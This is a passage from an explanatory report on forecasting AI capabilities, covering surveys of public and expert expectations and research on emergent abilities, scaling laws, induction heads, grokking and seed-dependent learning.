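Members of the public also take part in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The public's median was 3 hours, the experts' was 3.4 and the superforecasters' was 3.5, all about double the best model's 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would complete eight-hour tasks. The public's median was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028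 for superforecasters.

Together, the public's two median answers imply a doubling in about eight months, followed by less than one and a half doublings over the next ten years. Few respondents can have worked this out, and the two medians may not reflect any one person's view. Still, this is the opposite of expecting a leap. If people meant both answers, they expected progress to slow abruptly after 2026.

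### Personal use, news and fiction

Americans who use AI more also expect more from it. Among those who regularly use it at work, 56% thought that by 2030 it would be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks in the Anthropic study, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it, according to TecnoAndroid. Using AI may raise expectations because users see the tools improve, but people who already expect a lot from AI also have more reason to try it. In the Public Record survey, nearly two-thirds of people who used AI every day at both work and home called themselves early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the general public. These heavy users were less worried about every harm the survey listed, which Anthropic thinks is probably due to their outlook rather than their use of AI.

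Differences in occupation and AI use leave most of the gap between the public's expectations and those of Anthropic's staff unexplained. US workers thought, on average, that AI would be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic staff put the figure at 75%. The average was 33% among US workers in computing, engineering and science, and 40% among the regular AI users in that group. Those regular users were therefore about 12 points above the average for all US workers, while Anthropic staff were 47 points above it.

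IT之家 suggests reasons for the rest, including staff's larger budgets for AI tools and early access to unreleased models. TecnoAndroid doubts that access explains much, because it should also have given staff a higher opinion of what AI can do today. This is a good objection unless staff thought the question about today covered only released models. Recruitment may also matter, since some company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues said that people who believe in rapid progress tend to move to AI companies. Staff also work for a business whose value depends on how capable people expect AI to become.

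A separate survey of about 9,700 Claude users linked people's answers to records of how they used it. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most* reports that those who delegated more work to Claude expected it to take on a larger share of their work in the coming year. However, people in occupations with high and low exposure to AI expected similar increases. Those two groups should have differed if people based their forecasts mainly on what AI was already doing in their own occupation, so some of them may have a general belief that AI will keep improving. The survey did not cover people who avoid AI, because everyone in it had chosen to use Claude.

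The link between AI use and attitudes toward AI can reverse depending on whether one compares individuals or countries. Within the United States, 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never use it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy nations with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Something other than use must differ between countries, such as wages, job security or trust in government.

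There is even less evidence on how news, company statements and fiction affect expectations. The truck driver in the Los Angeles Times article brought up the film *Terminator* and said that people relate to it, but one remark cannot show that a film changed anyone's forecast. Only 15% of Americans in the Public Record survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People who lack that trust may also discount the companies' predictions, although a person can distrust a company's decisions and still believe its forecasts. All of this evidence is correlational. None of these surveys randomly assigned people to use AI, read a news story or hear a company's forecast, which researchers would have to do to find out whether these things change expectations.

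### Whether misunderstanding explains the difference

Many AI researchers think people worry about AI largely because they misunderstand it. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to "misunderstandings of AI research". Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely", 44% "to a large extent", 29% "somewhat", and 17% "not much" or "hardly at all". The top two answers together made up 55%, compared with 59% in 2022. The question did not specify whose concerns or which misunderstandings, so respondents may have had anyone from neighbours to fellow researchers in mind.

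Many researchers are also seriously concerned about AI. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in the same survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. *Mapping AI resistance* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in a newer round of the survey, released in September 2026, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a comparably severe loss of control at 10%. The researchers who blame misunderstanding may not be the ones who give high probabilities, but being concerned about AI does not mean that a person knows little about it.

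Misunderstanding is also a poor explanation for the public's forecasts. The public expects slower progress than insiders do, and it should expect faster progress if ignorance were making people imagine wild leaps. The public may well be wrong about AI, but if so, it is more likely to be underestimating it. It also does not seem badly informed about what current systems can do, since its answers on complex tasks were close to those of Anthropic's staff. However, these surveys report no test of whether people understand how the systems work.

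Superforecasters, who are not selected for expertise in AI, expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks two years earlier than experts did and nine years earlier than the public did. If technical knowledge were the main cause of the difference between experts and the public, the superforecasters' forecasts should have been closer to the public's. This suggests that habits such as checking trends matter more than knowing how models work, though the evidence is indirect and superforecasters may have read a lot about AI. Experts also disagree with one another. In all three rounds that Grace and colleagues report, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

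People's attitudes toward AI, as opposed to their forecasts, seem to depend a good deal on their circumstances. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll cited by The Korea Times, 60% of Americans in households with incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in their everyday lives, compared with 26% in households with incomes below $50,000. Education could account for some of that difference, but in the Public Record survey, Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than those who had not gone beyond high school. The postgraduates' jobs overlap more with what AI can do, so their extra worry may be reasonable.

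Researchers and the public also seem to differ on how fast they want AI to progress. In a 2023 survey, 35% of AI researchers said a slower pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said a faster one would. The question differs from AP-NORC's and was asked three years earlier, but most researchers did not favor slowing down. People who agree on how fast AI is improving can still disagree about whether that is too fast, because they expect different shares of the gains and losses.

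Researchers could test the misunderstanding theory directly by teaching a random half of a sample how developers train models, then checking whether that half's forecasts moved closer to the experts'. The lessons could not cover why a model makes a particular choice, because researchers often do not know. In the 2023 survey, 61% of the researchers asked thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices.

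## Smooth training curves and jumps in test scores

As developers train larger language models, loss falls along a smooth curve, but scores on particular tests have sometimes stayed near zero across several model sizes and then risen sharply. Since 2022 researchers have disputed whether such jumps reflect a change in the models or only the way the tests are scored. The dispute matters for forecasting because if a jump comes from the scoring, a smoother measure of the same ability should give some warning of it.

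### The first reports of emergence

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues drew attention to the contrast between smooth training curves and jumps in test scores in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). One of their examples is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% (guessing gives 25%). The version with 280 billion scored 60%.

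Ganguli and colleagues compared a single ability to a day's weather, which is harder to predict than a season's average. Addition makes up a tiny part of the text that a model learns to predict, so a model can get much better at it without a visible bend in the overall loss curve. The analogy explains how an ability can jump while the overall loss falls smoothly, but not why it jumps instead of improving gradually. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was unclear when or why this happens.

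*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "emergent abilities" in the sense defined earlier. Typically, scores stay close to chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. The paper gives dozens of examples, including Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on this test, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM model later succeeded without the changes they had suggested, using about eight times as much computing power. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from GPT-3's results that larger models of this kind would keep failing.

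The model size at which an ability appears can change. Wei and colleagues warned that better training data might lower it, and this soon happened with MMLU. GPT-3 had needed 175 billion parameters to do clearly better than guessing, but a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA outscored it. Meta had trained this model with less computing power, but on more and better-filtered text.

### How exact-match scoring produces a jump

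Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Their argument starts with a task whose answer is several tokens long, such as a sum written out digit by digit. Let p be the probability that a model gets any one token right, and L the number of tokens in the answer. Under exact-match scoring, the model gets credit only if the whole answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of this is p multiplied by itself L times:

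exact-match score = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these scores:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Loss per token (−ln p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score (p^10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five expected errors but raises the score only to 11%. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and raises the score by about 55 percentage points.

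In terms of loss, the same formula is e^(−L × loss). Suppose each of five models is ten times the size of the one before, and the loss on each answer token starts at 0.69 and halves from each model to the next. The models would score 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65% on ten-token answers, and 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% on one-token answers. The loss falls smoothly in both cases, but on the ten-token answers an ability seems to appear with the third model.

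Small test sets make early improvement hard to see. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and will then look no better than a model without the ability. Large gaps between model sizes also hide gradual improvement. The largest of the four GPT-3 models available to Schaeffer and colleagues was 26 times the size of the next, so even a gradual rise between those two would have looked like a jump.

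They tested their explanation on multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, the ability to give answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance under exact-match scoring. Scores also fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

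The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. For example, a model that fails to carry a one may get two neighbouring digits wrong. When errors cluster like this, more answers are entirely right than the formula predicts, and the exact-match score climbs less steeply. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, the exact-match score is p.

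The formula also gives a rough idea of how much of GPT-3's jump in addition the scoring rule can explain. If an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of 43% and 93%. That rise is smaller, but it is still a large improvement from one model size to the next.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for evidence beyond arithmetic in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. In a list of emergent abilities that other researchers had labelled by hand, more than 92% of the cases appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. This share is informative because BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and at most 5 of its 39 scoring rules showed any sign of emergence. Some of Google's LaMDA models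 had also shown jumps under the multiple-choice rule, but these disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. The researchers also created jumps on purpose by applying a sharp scoring rule to simple image networks.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about larger models gaining unpredictable abilities. That suggestion goes further than the evidence, which covers only particular tests and model families.

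Wei and colleagues had already considered the same explanation in 2022, warning that exact-match scoring could make gradual improvement look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answer, as measured by loss, while their scores stayed flat. But they thought the explanation was incomplete.

### Jumps that remain under other scoring rules

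One of their reasons was that many emergent abilities appear in classification tests, where the model only has to choose an option, not get a long string of tokens right. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists did not think the 2023 study had fully dispelled emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) says that smoother scoring removed the abruptness for "some of the capabilities" that Wei's team had listed.

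In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems), every model scored at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2.

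On the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the right option, which has no all-or-nothing step. This probability stayed flat until loss reached the same threshold, then began to rise. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the threshold, but not because the models had learned any answers. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can halve its score just by spreading its confidence evenly across the options. Before the threshold, none of the models did better than 0.75. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement under the Brier score could have the same cause.

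In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found that emergence remained when they measured the probability of the right answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar result from a much smaller experiment, in which small models learned to recall and continue sequences from earlier in their input. The larger models learned to do this after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes mostly gained each skill at about the same loss. The smallest model gained one of the skills at a slightly higher loss.

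These results make it unlikely that scoring explains every case of emergence. But the thresholds that Du and colleagues found are where improvement begins, and MMLU scores then rose gradually as loss fell. Before the threshold, scores are flat, so forecasters cannot use them to tell how far away the improvement is.

A fixed loss threshold also explains why the size threshold moves. If an ability appears when loss reaches a threshold T, the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β gives the number of parameters, N, that the model needs:

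N = (A / (T − E − B/D^β))^(1/α)

With more training text (a larger D), B/D^β gets smaller, the bracket below A gets larger, and a smaller model is enough. For example, if α is 0.3 and the bracket rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the model needs a little over half as many parameters. This is one way a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA can overtake GPT-3.

Loss thresholds are less useful for predicting the next ability. The value of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text and using the same tokenizer, so it cannot be compared with the losses OpenAI has published for its own code. Du and colleagues found this threshold by looking at abilities their models had already gained, and they warn that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales. OpenAI expects new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but no one has yet observed a threshold there.

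Snell and colleagues also object to the mirage argument on the grounds that the all-or-nothing score may be the one people care about. One wrong digit in an account number sends a bank transfer to the wrong account, and one wrong character can stop a program from running. In such cases an AI system can go from useless to useful over a small range of p, and the jump in its usefulness is real even if p rises smoothly. Someone who can measure p in today's models and extend its trend may still be able to use the formula to predict the jump.

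### From computing power to a score

To predict a test score before training a model, a forecaster has to estimate the loss from the computing power, the probability of a right answer from the loss, and the score from that probability. Researchers understand the first step best, but two influential studies reached contradictory conclusions about how developers should use more computing power. The first, from 2020, concluded that they should mainly enlarge the model, and the second, from 2022, that they should increase the model and the training text at the same rate. Developers who followed the first study trained their models on too little text.

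In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied this step in models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. Earlier researchers had found scaling laws unreliable in models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie's team traced much of the problem to hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. In the smallest models, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings brought the loss close to the best possible, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million parameters. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

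Lourie and colleagues used models of 4 million to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of the 268-million-parameter model, which was about eight times larger than any in the fit. Predictions for much larger models were unreliable. When they fitted the law to different samples of training runs, the curves were similar near the data but gave widely different values for the minimum that loss would eventually approach. A small error in the fit matters little for a model slightly larger than those already trained, but it can make a forecast badly wrong for one that is thousands of times larger.

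The next step is harder because overall loss is an average over a vast amount of text, whereas a test question concerns only a few tokens. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked how five families of models performed on individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The first results were encouraging. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability that models assigned to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with the computing power used to train them.

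Much of this predictability disappears when the wrong options enter the calculation. The scoring software keeps only the probabilities of the listed options and rescales them to add up to 100%. After this step, only 40% of the ARC questions still had a correlation above 0.75. The software then takes the most probable option as the model's answer and marks it right or wrong, which weakens the correlation further.

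Suppose a model gives 40% to the right option on a four-option question. If each wrong option has 20%, the model gets the question right. If one of them has 50%, it gets the question wrong. A larger model may even lose a mark that a smaller one earned:

| | Right option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | Right |
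| Larger model | 40% | 50% | 5% | 5% | Wrong |

Wrong options can gain probability as models improve, perhaps because better models give plausible answers more probability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options, before rescaling, usually rose together as computing power increased. But among cases with the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging the probability of wrong options over many questions does not solve this problem, because a shift from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is competing with the right option. A forecaster would need to predict the probability of each option on each question separately.

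Using the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, even though in the 2023 study it had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results. A score that changes smoothly is therefore not necessarily easy to predict.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly in what they call a breakthrough. Of these patterns, only a breakthrough resembles emergence, so many of these tasks were hard to predict for reasons unrelated to sudden gains.

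Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend. On CommonsenseQA, one group of researchers found a clean trend, while another found that scores rose and fell. The groups gave models different numbers of answer options, which may have contributed to the difference, given how much the wrong options matter. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

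The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared two collections of training text by how well models did on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. Models trained on one collection did better for a given loss on web text, but models trained on the other did better for a given loss on computer code. OpenAI's loss figures may therefore be a better guide to some abilities than to others.

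These results mostly come from small open models, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods might make scores more predictable. Averages may already be easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found clearer trends after combining dozens of benchmarks. Combining scores also means that an index like Epoch AI's can rise steadily while individual scores within it jump.

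### Predicting an ability before it appears

If every existing model scores at chance level on a test, researchers have no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues partly solved this problem with finetuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Finetuned models began to do better than chance at a higher loss, and therefore earlier, than models that saw only a few examples in their prompt. With more finetuning examples, the ability appeared earlier still. So the researchers could measure the loss at which it appeared for several amounts of finetuning data, then extend the trend back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

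They described the score with a line that is flat until loss reaches a threshold T and then rises:

score = B + A × max(T − loss, 0)

Here B is the score before the ability appears and A is how quickly the score rises afterwards. The threshold depends on D, the number of finetuning examples, according to a second formula:

T = C + k × (log D)^a

The researchers estimated the constants from finetuned versions of weaker models. To predict the threshold without finetuning, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

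Snell and colleagues tried this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical. Larger open models had already shown emergence on all four, so they could check their predictions. They predicted each threshold to within 0.1 units of loss, and often more closely. In some cases they succeeded using only models trained with a quarter of the computing power needed to reach the threshold.

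A fourfold lead in computing power may not give much warning. Kearns uses Epoch AI's data to show that the computing power used to train language models has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes less than nine months, and better training methods would shorten that time.

The possible error of 0.1 is also quite large. OpenAI's loss, though measured on different text, fell by only slightly more than 0.1 between GPT-4 and the company's 2026 models. So a fairly accurate prediction of a loss threshold can leave the date very uncertain.

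Finetuning also requires examples of the task, so the method can only predict abilities that someone has thought to test for. It is designed to find the point where an ability begins, and is less suited to predicting how quickly scores will rise afterwards. Its clearest practical use may be as a warning, because if a model that fails a test does well after a little finetuning, a somewhat stronger model may soon pass without finetuning.

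Other researchers try to predict scores from existing models, without training new ones. "Observational scaling laws" reduce each model's results on many benchmarks to a few numbers that are supposed to represent its capabilities, then use these numbers to predict its performance on a new task. Kearns found that the main number mostly tracked model size, and that the method fitted its original benchmarks too closely. His alternative, which estimates capabilities partly from model size and allows for errors in the benchmarks, was more accurate on benchmarks left out of the fit. But neither method reveals much about an ability when every model is still guessing on the test.

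Small experiments are more useful for choosing between designs. Lourie and colleagues used them to test whether normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range, should go before or after the network's main calculations. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on putting them before. The researchers reached the same answer using models with at most 134 million parameters. All their runs together used about as much compute as training a handful of models with a billion parameters.

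Even so, their result became uncertain when they extended it to much larger models. If they allowed each design a different lowest possible loss, the design that usually did worse seemed to overtake the other beyond the sizes they had tested. If they assumed the same lowest possible loss for both, the usual winner stayed ahead. They could not tell from their experiments which assumption was right.

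Lourie and colleagues could compare designs by loss because they kept the training data the same. Models trained on the same data to equal loss tend to have equal abilities, even if nobody can list those abilities in advance. A company can therefore use small experiments to find out which design reaches a given loss with less compute, as long as it doesn't change the data. If the data changes, models with the same loss may have different abilities. Training after pretraining can also weaken the link between loss and test scores, as the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 suggests.

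## How abilities appear abruptly during training

Comparing finished models can show that an ability has appeared, but not what changed inside the network. To find out, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, throughout training and compare the last one that failed at a task with the first one that succeeded. They have done this mostly with small models and simple skills, and in several cases they can identify the parts of the network responsible.

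### Attention heads and induction heads

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that represents the token and its context, and every layer updates this list. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The head gives each of these tokens a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and copies information from them in those proportions. One head might put nearly all its weight on the previous token, and another on an earlier name. These weights are called the head's attention pattern. Each layer has several heads, and training determines what information each one brings in.

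*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of attention heads that together continue repeated text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" has just appeared again. A head in an early layer has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, finds the word with that mark and makes "Dursley" more probable as the next word. The same rule works for any two tokens, including random ones that never occur together in ordinary text.

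The researchers analysed 34 transformers throughout training and measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve as it reads further into a text. They scored this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4, and then stayed there. At 0.4, a model typically gives the right 500th token about 1.5 times the probability that it gives the right 50th token. Induction heads formed during the same period. Neither change occurred in one-layer models, which have no earlier layer to mark the words.

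Two experiments suggest that the heads caused the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single layer could do both the marking and the searching, one-layer models also improved suddenly, and deeper models improved earlier. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. The evidence for large models is weaker. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and had as few as 15 checkpoints for the large ones. Something else that formed at the same time, such as a general ability to combine layers, might have produced both the heads and the improvement.

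The marking head and the searching head are of little use without each other, which may be one reason the skill arrives suddenly. Longer texts also make the right pattern harder to find. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer the time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the wait. The network may still improve during that time. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that early in training, heads in the first layer of a small transformer reduced the loss directly, perhaps by a simpler method. Once induction heads had formed, removing that direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

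### Grokking and hidden progress

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to succeed on examples it has not seen. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a one-layer transformer that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but failed on the other 70%. After around 10,000 epochs (passes over the training examples), its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

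The researchers then worked out how the finished network added. It represents each number as a position on a circle and adds by rotating, like a clock hand. It does this at five frequencies at once, producing five waves that all peak together only at the right answer. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing nearly everything else improved it, cutting the loss by 70%.

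Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies mattered, they looked for them in earlier checkpoints. They measured the loss using only those frequencies, which tracks how good the rotation method is. They also measured the loss on the training sums without those frequencies, which shows how far the network still relies on memorised answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Inside the network |
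|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | The network memorises the training sums and makes no use of the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | The rotation method gradually takes over on the training sums |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

The rotation method had therefore been developing for about 8,000 epochs before the test score improved. The memorised answers presumably interfered with it on unseen sums until they were gone. Weight decay, a common setting that constantly pushes parameters towards zero, removed them because the rotation method works with smaller parameters than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok. With enough training sums, the loss on training and unseen sums fell at the same time, but the fall was still sharp.

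Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and they could construct their measures only after studying the finished network. More than three years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as typical for researchers to study the finished network first and construct measures afterward.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a different explanation of the plateau, in which a network can get stuck in a poor solution until random fluctuations in training push it out. The logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size (the number of examples used for each adjustment) divided by the learning rate (the size of the adjustments). Doubling the batch size would therefore roughly square the waiting time.

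The difference matters for forecasting. If a method is forming during the plateau, researchers can measure its progress, but if the plateau ends with a random push, the network's current state may be little help in predicting when. The escape theory reproduces the main features of grokking in a simple linear network, but it does not easily fit the clock experiment. Nanda's network grokked even though it used all its training sums for every adjustment, which meant there was no noise from random batches. Different tasks may have different kinds of plateau.

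### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

A network can gain every one of its skills suddenly and still have a total loss that falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how. They assume that knowledge comes in separate pieces, or quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact or a simple skill such as continuing a numbered list. Networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and the frequency of a skill falls as a power of its rank. The k-th most common skill is needed with probability

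p_k = c / k^(α+1)

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that each time a text calls for a skill the network lacks, the loss is higher by one unit. After the network has learned the n most common skills, the loss that remains is the sum over all the others:

remaining loss = p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ c / x^(α+1) dx = (c/α) × n^(−α)

If α is 0.5, four times as many skills halve the remaining loss, because 4^(−0.5) = 1/2. Dividing the frequency of the next skill by the remaining loss gives about α/n, which is the share of that loss the next skill removes:

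| Skills learned (n) | Remaining loss (100 at n = 100) | Share removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 400 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 1,600 | 25 | 0.03% |
| 6,400 | 12.5 | 0.008% |

The steps soon become too small to see. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the formula gives the A/N^α term of the scaling law. The loss falls more slowly with data than with model size because later skills are rarer. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), so with α = 0.5 a developer needs eight times as much text to halve it.

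Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks appeared at the assumed frequencies, with α = 0.4. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while total loss fell smoothly along a power law.

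The pattern is less clear in real language. The researchers also examined the loss of Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in size, on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because predicting most tokens takes many skills. That explanation may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small steps can reproduce almost any curve. The measured exponent for model size was about 0.083. If that is α, halving the remaining loss would take more than 4,000 times as many skills.

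The order in which networks learn skills is also uncertain. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time, no matter how rare the later ones are. The domino model seems to better match published scaling laws for how loss falls during training, though neither model fits all the observations. In both models, sudden gains can add up to smooth overall progress.

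### Success that depends on the random seed

Two training runs can have the same design and data but different random seeds, which set the network's starting parameters and the order of its examples. Developers rarely train a large model twice, so most scaling curves have one run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds and found that an ability can appear suddenly in one series of models and gradually in another.

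For one task, addition, the researchers trained models on examples of up to length 35 and tested them on length 40. They used 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned a general method and those that failed on the longer sums. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

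Suppose models of four increasing sizes have a 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% chance of learning an ability. A researcher who trains one model of each size has about a 75% chance of seeing a single switch from failure to success. Another researcher who uses different random seeds may see the switch at a different size, and both may conclude that they have found the size at which the ability emerges.

Size still matters, because no run succeeded below some minimum size. In the addition experiments, successful runs appeared quite suddenly once models had three layers, or two heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead of depth. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum. In a counting task, the share of runs that succeeded first fell and then rose as models got wider, although the successful runs kept improving.

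The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so exact-match scoring alone does not explain them.

The team also looked for clusters in larger language models. Training these from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not give answers in the required format. At 10%, some still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model already reached that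 level at 10%.

Training loss, by contrast, formed a single smooth cluster. That complicates the finding by Du and colleagues that models with equal loss perform about equally well, because near a threshold one model may succeed at a task while another with the same loss fails. But the Qwen experiment only approximates independent training, since all 80 versions started from the same pretrained lower layers. Much of the difference between them also came from whether they had learned to answer in the right format, which developers can usually teach with a few examples.

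A smaller experiment shows that chance can also decide which rule a model learns. To turn "The dog that can't bark will run" into a question, English speakers move "will" to the front. A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb would move "can't" instead. Both rules gave the right answer on every question example in the training data. Most of the six-layer models learned the English rule and scored 100% on new sentences where the two rules gave different answers, but some learned the other rule and scored zero.

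### Attention patterns that bring out an ability

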